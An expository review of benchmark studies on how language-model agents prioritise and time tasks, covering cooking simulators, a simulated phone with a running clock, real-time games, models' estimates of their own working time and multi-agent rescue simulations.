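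GPT-4o still failed on half the pairs, perhaps because a single recipe can contain the same trap. Wu and colleagues illustrate the format with a baked-potato recipe that lists melting the butter before 10 minutes of decorative cutting, even though the butter has to go on within 2 minutes of melting. A cook who follows the steps in the written order will miss that limit.

The simulator most often rejected an action because the agent had started a step before the steps it depended on. The agent could usually recover, because the simulator returned an explanation and let it try again, but most runs ended because the agent broke a time limit. With the constraints spelled out, this happened to GPT-4o in 70% of cases, which accounts for nearly all its failures. About 10% of the runs by the Llama and Qwen models ended because the agent got stuck in a loop or needed too many corrections.

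The comparison is slightly biased against time limits, because breaking one was the only kind of mistake that the rules made fatal the first time. Wu and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, keeping only those in which ignoring the time limits allowed a lot of overlapping work and respecting them allowed less. The 21.5% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-4o would fail to plan an ordinary dinner.

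GPT-4o also sometimes overlapped too little work. With time limits, it overlapped more than a simple search program that Wu and colleagues used for comparison, at least until its runs broke off. Without time limits, it achieved only 78% of the program's overlap. In one of these plans, for tacos and a tray of marshmallow bars, it started the long unattended steps in a poor order and had nothing to do during the last two. It seems to have had trouble judging when to start unattended steps, whether it overlapped too much work or too little.

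### Starting the slow step first

In other kitchens, the agent should fill idle time. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator in which an agent makes sandwiches, burgers, fried food and soup. If a burger patty needs cooking, the agent should put it on the stove before cutting the lettuce. There are two sets of tasks, each with ten recipes in ten different kitchens. In one set, any ingredient that needs cooking is already cooked. In the other, the agent has to cook raw meat, fry food and boil water, all of which take time. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

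GPT-4o with ReAct completed 47% of the tasks without waiting times and 11% of those with waiting times. None of the other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) completed more than 1% of the tasks with waiting times with any method.

The second set has longer tasks as well as waiting times. The fairest comparison is between the first three tasks in each set, which share most of their ingredients. GPT-4o completed 77% of these without waiting times and 30% with them, though the second version is still longer because it has an additional cooked or fried ingredient.

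The point at which the failed runs stopped suggests that many of them never got far enough for the order to matter much:

| GPT-4o with ReAct | Without waiting times | With waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that got at least halfway | 13.2% | 16.1% |
| Failed runs with more than half the work left | 41.5% | 58.6% |
| Failed runs that ended further from the goal than they began | 45.3% | 25.3% |

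In the tasks with waiting times, 53.4% of the failures came from breaking the rule that each station can hold only one item. An agent would try to put food on an occupied stove, fail, and often try again. The stove may be occupied because of an earlier ordering error, but repeatedly trying to use it is a more basic problem. Another 34.1% of the failures came from misunderstanding the goal.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues nevertheless call prioritisation critical, because GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of the runs in which it prioritised steps that could run unattended and in 6% of the others. But only 11 of the 100 runs succeeded. If both percentages cover those 100 runs, they amount to about 8 successes in 50 and 3 in 50, and the difference could easily be chance. An agent that starts the patty early may also understand the task better in other respects. The successful runs show trouble with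 ordering more directly, because only one of the 11 used the fewest possible steps. In the others the agent lost time, for example by standing by while something cooked.

Later agents have done much better in this kitchen. *ReCAP* (2025) describes an agent that breaks a task into smaller ones and revises the list as it works. On three tasks without waiting times, the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed 80% to 100% of runs, while ReAct completed 30% to 60%. Both agents could take up to four times the smallest number of steps, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the original 47%. A more generous limit gives an agent time to recover from its mistakes, but it also hides bad ordering. In tasks with waiting times, an agent that waits for every patty before touching the lettuce may well finish within the limit.

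Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) address idle time in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*. They argue that an agent that organises its work as a tree of subtasks tends to wait for one branch to finish before starting the next, so it stands idle while a pot fills. Their agent keeps a graph of the kitchen states it has visited, which lets it switch between subtasks, detect when it is repeating itself and look up what worked in similar situations. It can also see the immediate result of every possible action before choosing one. They report success-rate gains over the best earlier agents of up to 37% on tasks with waiting times and up to 19% on those without.

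### Several cooks and one finishing time

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the burger game, measured the finishing time itself. A model writes a complete plan for one to three cooks making up to four dishes. There are two stations of each kind, so the model has to divide the work between the cooks as well as order it. The earliest-deadline-first rule loses its guarantee when the work has to be divided in this way.

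GPT-5 produced a working plan in 65% of cases, ranging from 81% on easy recipes to 45% on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded slightly less than half the time, Claude Opus 4.1 in 13% of cases and Qwen3-Max-Preview in 2%. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step and predict the state of the kitchen raised its average to 73%. The same request made no clear difference to Gemini's results.

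In a smaller comparison, people solved every task. On easy recipes, GPT-5's successful plans took about as long as people's, but on hard recipes they took about 15% longer, even when the model reasoned step by step. The time comparison leaves out failed plans, which probably makes the model look better than it is.

A second cook made the successful plans much faster in most cases, but a third added little because there were only two stations of each kind. Claude, however, often had one cook working while the others waited, so its plans didn't benefit from additional cooks.

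The most informative result comes from a version of the test without a kitchen. The model receives a list of subtasks, how long each takes, which ones depend on others and how many workers there are, and must produce a schedule. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared these schedules with the best possible ones, which they calculated with a solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always produced valid schedules, which were on average about 2% longer than the optimum. Claude Opus 4.1's schedules were also always valid, but 7% to 9% longer than the optimum.

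Claude could schedule the abstract tasks quite well but failed in 87% of the kitchens, so its main problem there can't have been putting known tasks in order. The kitchen plans also had to include coordinates, plates and every pick-up and put-down, and one mistake in any of these could spoil the plan. A success rate from a detailed simulator can therefore be quite misleading about whether a model can prioritise.

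### Failures that appear later

In all these kitchens, the agent can break a rule without immediately seeing the consequences. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied such mistakes directly. It asked six models to write a complete sequence of actions for each of 100 cooking tasks. A program then carried out each plan and tracked details such as whether a chopping board had touched raw meat.

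Lu, Zhang and Zhang distinguish between immediate failures, in which an action is impossible, and latent failures, in which every action works but the result is wrong or unsafe. A cook who slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board commits a latent failure. Many latent failures are also irreversible. In this example, washing the board afterwards doesn't make the salad safe.

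| Model | Plans without any error | Plans with a latent failure | Plans without any error, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 56% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 29% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 52% | 0% |

The last column shows the effect of a prompt that makes the model predict what each action will change, check for problems and revise the action if necessary. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt reduced latent failures per plan by about 70%. The two smallest models gained very little.

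Most of the errors were unrelated to the order of steps. The simulated cook can hold only one object at a time, but the models kept having it pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. They also left the stove on. In one example, though, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong order, handling raw bacon and then touching the bread with unwashed hands. With the foresight prompt, it handled the bread and cheese before the bacon. The task had no deadline and neither order was faster, but handling the bacon first made the food unsafe.

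It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from foresight in general. Lu and colleagues tested the two parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. When the model only tracked the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only checked for safety problems, latent failures fell to 0.55. The model apparently needed a reminder to look for hazards as well as a way to predict them, and an agent in an unfamiliar job may have no one to write that reminder.

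Letting the agent act step by step and see the results didn't solve the problem either. With ReAct, GPT-5.4 had almost no immediate failures, because the simulator reported them at once. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, because they didn't show up until the end and the extra actions created more chances to contaminate something.

### The dispute over whether language models can plan

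Many researchers took such failures as evidence that language models can't plan and should leave long plans to other programs. They had good reasons in 2024. In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, the best of seven models, correctly described the result of a series of actions only 69% of the time and picked the one possible action out of four 71% of the time. A planner that often loses track of where things are is unlikely to order its actions well.

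They also asked the models directly about order, using three kinds of problem. In a necessary ordering, one goal can't be achieved until the other is done, as when someone has to open an outer door to reach an inner one. In a reasonable ordering, either goal can come first, but one order causes extra work. For example, someone building a tower of blocks should place the lower block first, or they will have to take the tower apart. An optimal ordering starts with the goal that takes the fewest actions from the current position.

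The same group, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby Tavor, concluded in *Evaluating Language Models Planning Capabilities on Goal Ordering Challenges* that models struggled most with reasonable orderings, which are sensible but not strictly required. Their figures in *What's the Plan?* only partly support this. GPT-4 Turbo got 86% of the necessary orderings right and 58% of the reasonable ones, but only 52% and 54% in two sets of optimal orderings, and guessing would have given 50%. The evidence that reasonable orderings are harder than necessary ones is more convincing. GPT-4o's mistake with the oil fits this well, since no dependency in the recipe prevents a cook from heating the oil first.

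The best argument for external programs is that they already order tasks reliably and with little computation. The search program in Recipe2Plan found a working plan for all 65 pairs, while GPT-4o alone found one for 14. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, and found the models strong but inconsistent. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues advise against using language-model agents for long tasks. They would have a planning program decide the sequence, such as flight, hotel and taxi, and let an agent choose the particular flight. In their demonstration, another module checks each booking and triggers replanning if, for instance, two times conflict.

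The strongest evidence on the other side is how quickly the models have improved at the problems that planning programs are built for. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best planning program, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The models had no tools, and some of their plans ran to hundreds of steps.

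To test whether the models had only learned to recognise familiar puzzles, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. GPT-5 dropped to 152 solved tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini often recognised the underlying puzzle despite the changed names. In the four of eight kinds of task where it didn't, it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before.

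This result refutes the claim that language models can't plan, but it is weaker evidence about prioritisation, because any plan that reached the goal counted, however long it was. The tasks had no deadlines, and no steps had to follow each other within five minutes. Corrêa and colleagues leave planning with time for future work, and they say that planning programs are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan. The abstract schedules in ParaCook are more relevant to prioritisation, and there the best models came within about 2% of the optimum. But a solver found the optimum itself, so these scores are no reason to prefer a language model once someone has listed the tasks, durations and dependencies.

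The weak point of the external approach is writing the task down formally. Lu and colleagues tested LLM+P, in which a language model translates the task into a formal language and a planning program solves it. The method failed on all 100 tasks because the translation didn't capture the unstated rules of the kitchen. For example, the program can't take into account that raw bacon contaminates bread unless the translation includes that fact.

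External checkers are similarly limited, because they can identify a mistake without helping the model find a better plan. Wu and colleagues took 20 plans that had failed in Recipe2Plan and gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, up to ten rounds of detailed criticism on each one. Each model repaired three. When they asked the models to speed up 18 plans that already worked, GPT-4o broke 8 of them and o1-mini broke 10.

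The successful methods also differ in how much they rely on the model's own reasoning. Li, Yan and Mortazavi's agent chooses its own actions, but it uses the simulator's exact rules to predict what each action would do. This is external help, although the program that supplies it never searches for a plan. The foresight prompt for SIMMER is a clearer example of success through reasoning, but almost half of GPT-5.4's plans still contained an error.

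For ordering tasks, it seems sensible to have the model read the recipe and ordinary code work out the timing. Once the three durations are known, code can find the earliest safe moment to heat the oil with two subtractions. GPT-4o read the recipes fairly well. On a scale that penalises both missed and invented answers, it scored about 91% for identifying which steps depend on others, 90% for shared equipment and 76% for steps that run unattended. With 13 steps in a recipe, even those error rates could spoil many plans, and Wu and colleagues do not report testing their search program on a model's reading of the recipes.

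## Deadlines that pass while the model is thinking

In the recipe tests, time stopped while the model thought about when to heat the oil, but most deadlines keep approaching while a model thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock runs while the model is thinking, then repeated the timed tasks with the clock stopped. The difference between the two scores shows how much slow decisions lowered the agents' scores.

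### A simulated phone

The phone has twelve apps, including email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cabs, and holds the contacts, messages and appointments of a fictional owner. The agent acts on the owner's behalf, using 101 tools to read or change the apps' contents. Friends reply, goods come into stock and cabs arrive whether or not the agent is ready.

Gaia2 has 800 basic tasks, 160 of which are Time tasks. Each Time task fits within five minutes and requires the agent to act at a set time (for example, in two minutes) or as soon as something happens (for example, when a pair of shoes comes into stock). A checking program compares every change the agent makes with a list of the correct ones. A timed action may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The agent can read any amount without penalty, but it fails the whole task if a change is missing, unnecessary or badly timed.

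In one Time task, the owner wants the agent to ask each of today's colleagues who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after 3 minutes. A good run goes like this:

1. The agent finds the colleagues in the calendar and sends each of them a message.
2. It calls a waiting tool. As Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025), in *ARE*, explain, the simulation then skips from event to event, so nobody has to sit through the 3 minutes.
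3. If a colleague replies, the phone adds a notification to what the model reads at its next step.
4. If nobody has replied, the agent orders the cab between 2:55 and 3:25 after the messages.

The agent makes one tool call per step, and each step takes thinking time. Suppose the model needs 20 seconds per step, and the agent waits exactly 3 minutes, looks up the pick-up address and then orders the cab. The order goes out at 3:40, which is 15 seconds too late. If the agent had looked up the address before waiting, the order would have gone out at 3:20, in time. Looking up the address first takes the same skill as putting the patty on the stove before cutting the lettuce.

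### Stopping the clock

GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting passed none of the Time tasks in three attempts at each when the clock ran during thinking, but passed 34.4% when the clock stopped. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The models and tasks were the same in both conditions, so thinking time must have caused many of the failures. Thinking time depends partly on the speed of the companies' servers, so a model's score could change without any change to the model.

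Froger and colleagues also found that models gave up punctuality for skill at Execution tasks, which require a series of changes but have no set moment for them. GPT-5 shows this most clearly:

| Model | Execution tasks passed | Time tasks passed, clock running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
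| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% | 0.4% |

The pattern doesn't hold across models. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking ranked second on Execution and first on Time, while Llama 3.3 did badly on both. Lateness evidently comes from thinking for a long time rather than from being good at tasks, and GPT-5 needed to think for a long time to do well.

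Even with the clock stopped, GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the Time tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet almost three quarters. Many of these failures may have little to do with time, since an agent that can't reliably work out what to change on the phone will fail however long it has. In Gaia2's Adaptability tasks, the agent also has to react to events, such as a friend proposing a different date, but the hard part is changing the plan, not acting at a set moment. GPT-5 passed 40.4% of those tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet 38.1%, not very far above their stopped-clock scores.

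Allowing only one call at a time may also lower Time scores, because some Time tasks require several actions within a narrow window. Froger and colleagues let three of the models, including GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, make several calls at once. With the clock running, the Time scores changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. GPT-5 with low reasoning finished these tasks 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

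Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the models themselves, particularly their sequential reasoning and planning over time. They note that even with simultaneous calls, scores stay far below those achieved with the clock stopped. But that gap measures the effect of slow thinking, so it is weak evidence about planning. A better test would allow simultaneous calls with the clock stopped.

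The Time tasks are also a weak test of how an agent chooses between tasks. An agent that orders the cab at 3:40 has made the right decision too late, which was one of the possible explanations for the neglected burgers.

### Newer models on the same phone

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran the 800 tasks with five newer models, each inside three surrounding programs (Claude Code, Hermes and Codex). The clock kept running while the models thought.

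| Time tasks passed | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9.4% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 28.1% | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| GLM-5.3F | 27.5% | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | 22.5% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.0% | 28.1% | 25.6% |

All fifteen scores are higher than the best one in the original study, but part of the improvement may come from a change in grading. In the original version, the agent's first message to the owner ends its turn, and the checking program grades what it has done so far. An agent that writes "I've sent the messages and will check back in 3 minutes" therefore fails, even if it would have ordered the cab on time. Jung and colleagues let the agent carry on and graded the whole run at the end. Premature messages could also explain some of the failures that Froger and colleagues saw with the clock stopped.

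Models still do poorly on tasks that depend on timing. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code passed 92.5% of the tasks that only require finding information and 81.9% of the Execution tasks, but 28.1% of the Time tasks. The same model passed half as many Time tasks in Codex as in Claude Code. Jung and colleagues note that the scores partly depend on how fast each surrounding program and server is. They don't report results with the clock stopped, so it isn't clear how many of the newer models' failures come from slow thinking.

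In one successful run, Sonnet 5 emailed four people about a film night and told the owner which day it had chosen. The replies came between 107 and 200 seconds later. The agent booked a cab for the first person 17.5 seconds after they replied, and added the film night to the calendar 12.9 seconds after the last reply. Under Gaia2's rules, an action that should happen immediately must come within 27 seconds of the event. If that limit applied to the cab, the agent had less than 10 seconds to spare, and a model half as fast would have failed the task.

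### Games that advance with every few thousand tokens

Server speeds vary from day to day, so tests with a real clock are hard to repeat exactly. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead measures time in tokens, the pieces of text a language model writes one at a time. Its games advance one step each time the model writes a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 under the lowest time pressure to 4,000 under the highest. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one.

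Tokens are a good stand-in for time. The DeepSeek models in the study took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens take a little over six minutes. The time pressure was therefore gentle. At 8,000 tokens per step, a 100-step game lasts more than ten hours, whereas a step in the burger kitchen lasts a quarter of a second, long enough for about five tokens.

The agent plays three games. In Freeway, it crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it makes onion soup with a scripted partner. By default, the player in Freeway and the snake keep moving in the same direction, while the cook stands idle.

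Wen and colleagues first tried a fast agent and a slow one. The fast agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without lengthy reasoning and chose a new move at every step. The slow agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a whole series of moves, by which time the game might look quite different. AgileThinker, their own design, combines the two:

1. R1 starts reasoning about the game as it stands, and continues while the game moves on.
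2. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far.
3. V3 chooses the next move, following R1's reasoning where it still applies.

In DPT-Agent, the burger-kitchen design, the fast part was a fixed-rule program that had to wait for the model to finish its answers. V3, by contrast, can use R1's reasoning before R1 has finished.

In one game of Snake, V3 on its own went straight for the nearest apple and crashed three moves later. With R1's reasoning, it went for a safer apple first. R1 was still thinking about the board as it had been two steps earlier, but it had worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a crash and that the apple would last long enough to leave until later. This is an example of using slack, since the agent could put off the nearest apple only because it had time left.

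The Overcooked scores below come from the medium-sized kitchen.

| Tokens per step | V3 alone | R1 alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

A score of 1 equals 56 points, the best result any agent achieved and exactly what two soups are worth when the agent fetches the dish, fills it and serves the soup each time. R1 reached this score when it had enough time, but became almost useless when Wen and colleagues halved the time per step. V3 always answered in time but played poorly. AgileThinker's score fell much less than R1's as time pressure increased.

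AgileThinker still scored 0.85 at 8,000 tokens per step when its two models had to take turns, so its advantage doesn't seem to come only from the extra tokens that two models produce in parallel. With a real clock and six-minute steps, it scored 0.89, against 0.57 for V3 and 0.00 for R1. But with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in the largest kitchen, at 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.45, while the fast mode alone scored 0.52.

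Wen and colleagues don't mention deadlines for the soup orders, so these scores measure whether an agent can keep up with the kitchen, not whether it takes urgent orders first. One of their side experiments, in which R1 wrote short programs to control the cook, is closer to a prioritisation failure. When the cook was holding an onion and a soup was ready, one program put the onion in an empty pot first and another served the soup first. Either program alone would have kept to one ranking, but the agent went back and forth between the two actions.

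### Training a model to decide when to stop thinking

In AgileThinker, the designers decide in advance how much of each step the fast model gets. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, argue that the right amount of thinking depends on the situation, so the model should learn to choose it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for success in Snake and in Frogger, a road-crossing game like Freeway. The training uses three techniques:

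1. The game keeps moving while the model is thinking, so the model learns from the cost of delay.
2. The model sees each new state of the game as it happens, in the middle of its reasoning, and can change its mind before acting.
3. Training starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up on a fixed schedule until it reaches the target speed.

Schneider and colleagues tested the model at speeds from 400 down to 50 tokens per step. On the kinds of task it had trained on, it earned on average 33% more reward than the best method that involved no real-time training, and on new kinds it earned 55% more. One of the new tasks was a round trip across the road. In another, the snake had to eat five numbered pieces of food in ascending order.

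These averages leave out the strongest competitor, a model that also trained against the clock but with a fixed limit on its thinking before each move. On familiar tasks, both models beat one that acts without reasoning, by 33% with the three techniques and by 15% with the fixed limit. The techniques still helped, but by less than the averages suggest.

The team added the techniques one at a time to see which mattered. On familiar Snake tasks at the highest speed, a model trained with the clock stopped got 0.02 of the possible reward. Training with the clock running raised this to 0.55, seeing new states while thinking raised it to 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar Snake task, almost all the gain came from the first technique, and the other two together only raised the reward from 0.52 to 0.60.

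Schneider and colleagues also separated two ways of losing: being hit while still thinking, and making a wrong move. At 50 tokens per step, the round trip in Frogger ended as follows:

| Training | Won | Lost while still thinking | Lost through a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock stopped | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| All three techniques | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

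The same two columns would show whether an order in the cooking game expired because the agent was still thinking or because it had chosen to do something else.

At 400 tokens per step, the fixed limit did slightly better, winning 97.2% of games against 94.6%. Learning when to stop thinking helps once time is short. The games don't test whether a model can choose which task to do first, because Frogger has only one road to cross and the rules of the numbered Snake task dictate the order. It isn't clear how well the method would work with larger models or outside simple games. Schneider and colleagues point out that the gradual speed-up requires control over how fast the environment runs.

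### Knowing how long the work will take

To skip a hopeless order or start a slow one early, an agent has to know its slack. For a language model, that calculation includes its own thinking:

slack = time left − time to decide − time to do the work

The surrounding program can supply the first number, but the agent often has to estimate the other two. Garikaparthi (2026) found in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models are bad at this. He asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing code, summarising and answering questions, and then timed them.

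| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o often predicted roughly the time a person would need. The two smaller models' estimates were closer on average but had no clear relation to how long each task took.

Suppose GPT-5 needs 10 seconds for a job due in 30, which leaves 20 seconds of slack. If it overestimates by its usual factor of six, it expects to need about 60 seconds and calculates its slack as −30 seconds. It would then skip a job it could have finished, and the skip would look sensible in its written reasoning. OLMo3-7B would tend to make the opposite mistake on hard tasks. Its estimates for tasks labelled very hard were 0.39 times the actual duration, so it might start a job it could not finish in time.

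Some scheduling rules don't need accurate estimates of how long tasks take. The earliest-deadline-first rule ignores durations altogether. Smith's rule still works if an agent exaggerates every duration by the same factor, because the ranking stays the same. With the same exaggeration, the Moore-Hodgson algorithm would still identify the longest task correctly, but it would calculate an overload where there is none and drop tasks unnecessarily.

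Garikaparthi also tested whether the models could at least tell which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs, but on 26 difficult pairs he selected, their scores fell to between 46% and 58%, close to guessing. In eleven of these pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of the eleven right. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that GPT-5 judges duration by how complicated a task sounds.

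He may be right, but eleven pairs is very few. If all four models had guessed, the chance of at least one doing this badly would have been about one in eight. The differences in duration could also be tiny. In one pair, the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, and an agent would rarely miss a deadline by confusing those. The random pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four, are more like a choice between a lettuce burger and a beef-and-lettuce burger.

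The models' estimates were no better after the tasks were finished. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In a smaller test with six longer jobs, such as building a web page or fixing a program, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes. Estimates made before these jobs were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

Garikaparthi gave the models no clock during these tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents that could look up the time. The researchers collected 222 tasks from 18 existing tests, ranging from quiz questions to research projects. They told the agent to work on each task "for a full" 5 minutes, 2 hours or some other period between one minute and 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times from scratch, and the requested time usually quadrupled with each new attempt.

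| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It overran on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Fable kept time about as badly when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran it in Codex, so the surrounding program wasn't the main cause of the poor timekeeping.

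Stopping early is usually harmless if the work is finished, but running over could mean missing a deadline. Even Astra overran about three quarters of the shortest requests by more than 5%, though usually not by much. However, an instruction to work for a full 5 minutes sounds like a minimum, so an agent that runs slightly over it might well still respect a deadline.

An agent can also keep to the requested time without working for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs, and in 14 of them the agent appeared to finish its work and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. If other jobs are waiting, an agent should start one of them instead.

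The agents' forecasts of how long a task will take matter more for calculating slack than their ability to fill a given period. These forecasts were mostly too long, as GPT-5's were in Garikaparthi's experiment. After working, the agents relied heavily on written evidence of the time to estimate how long they had taken. When the experimenters removed this evidence from the record, the typical error grew by a factor of five for Sol, two and a half for Astra and almost two for Fable.

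Garikaparthi argues that external timestamps won't solve the problem and that models need training with explicit information about time. Astra's results suggest that a clock can be enough to track time already spent. Forecasting is harder because a clock can't show how long a job will take. Knowing the time also doesn't help an agent that doesn't act on it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite the TicToc test, in which agents had to judge whether their information was out of date and kept failing even when they had timestamps. They also cite *Real-Time Deadlines*, a study by Sehgal and colleagues (2026) in which agents negotiate under a deadline with different kinds of feedback about it.

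The time to decide is the easiest part of the calculation to move from the model to the surrounding program, because the program can measure how long recent answers took. In the cab task, a program that had timed the model at 20 seconds per step could wake it 20 seconds before the 3 minutes were up. The model would have the address at 3:00, find no reply, and order the cab at 3:20.

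## Language models against simple rules in rescue and vehicle computing

A surrounding program that times the model can help it decide on time, but can't improve the decision. Two simulations, one of a rescue and one of computing for self-driving cars, test whether a language model chooses tasks better than a short fixed rule. Neither appears to penalise the model for the time it spends thinking. In the burger game, the fixed-rule program beat every model that replaced it, but the models lost points there because they answered slowly.

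### Rescuing victims with limited supplies

*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (de Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) represents a building as a graph, with rooms as points and their connections as lines. A room holds at most one victim, who needs some combination of water, food and medicine and is labelled "urgent" or "not urgent". The agents know the whole map and every victim's needs, and each carries a limited stock of supplies. On its turn, an agent moves to a neighbouring room or hands over an item, then sends the others a message. The team scores one point for each victim who gets everything they need, and the mission fails if it takes more than 60 steps.

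Eight open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, all versions of Cogito, Qwen and Mistral, played each scenario twice, once with no randomness in their answers and once with a moderate amount. A fixed rule played each scenario once. An agent that follows the rule does this:

1. If it has no target, it lists the victims it has supplies for.
2. It strikes out any victim whom a closer agent could help fully.
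3. It picks the victim for whom it can meet the most needs, taking distance into account. If the list is empty, it stops.
4. It moves one room along the shortest route to its target or, once there, hands over an item.
5. When the victim has everything, or the agent has nothing more to give them, it drops the target and chooses again.

The second step lets the agents divide the work without talking to each other.

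The rule saved 34 victims. The best model, Cogito 32B, saved 28.5 on average over its two attempts, and the worst, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, saved 20. The scenarios seem to have contained 35 victims in all, because the eight models together saved 188 without randomness, which de Carvalho Silva and Macharet give as 67.1%. If so, the rule missed one victim, and the models missed about eleven on average.

One scenario had two agents and two victims, and each agent carried exactly what one of the victims needed. The agent that moved first, Alpha, had the supplies for the non-urgent victim, so it should have left the urgent one to its partner, Bravo. Eight of the 16 runs failed. In five of them, the agents began by choosing victims whose needs didn't match their supplies. Six of the failed runs ended because an agent called off the mission while someone still needed help, in one case after Bravo wrongly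 concluded that it had already helped a victim. In the other two, the agents got stuck in a loop of reasoning and stopped acting.

Alpha and Bravo could still have saved both people after choosing the wrong victim first. Several agents may help the same victim, and the team had exactly the supplies it needed, so the rescue would only have taken some extra walking. The first choice had zero regret as long as enough steps remained. The agents lost the victim because they gave up, whereas an agent following the rule continues until its list is empty.

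In another scenario, each agent had to walk past a nearby victim to reach the one across the map whose needs matched its supplies. Nine of the 16 runs succeeded, most of them in less than twice as many steps as the rule. One took ten times as many because an agent couldn't work out how to get to a victim's room, whereas the rule got its route from a standard shortest-path algorithm. So the gap between 34 and 28.5 reflects navigation and keeping track of events as well as the choice of victim. A cleaner test of prioritisation would have the model choose a victim and use ordinary code to move the agent there.

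The models sometimes divided the work well. In a third scenario, Cogito 32B had Alpha take the urgent victim and leave the others to Bravo, who followed the plan.

### Getting to urgent victims sooner

All eight models reached and helped urgent victims in fewer steps than the rule. De Carvalho Silva and Macharet conclude that the models understood the urgency labels and prioritised accordingly. Every model did better relative to the rule on urgent victims than on non-urgent ones, so the models probably did respond to the labels, but this is weak evidence of good judgement.

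The rule used urgency only to break ties, and the published steps leave out even that. An agent could beat it at reaching urgent victims first by giving the urgency label any weight. Adding one line to the rule would make it put urgent victims first, but de Carvalho Silva and Macharet didn't test such a version.

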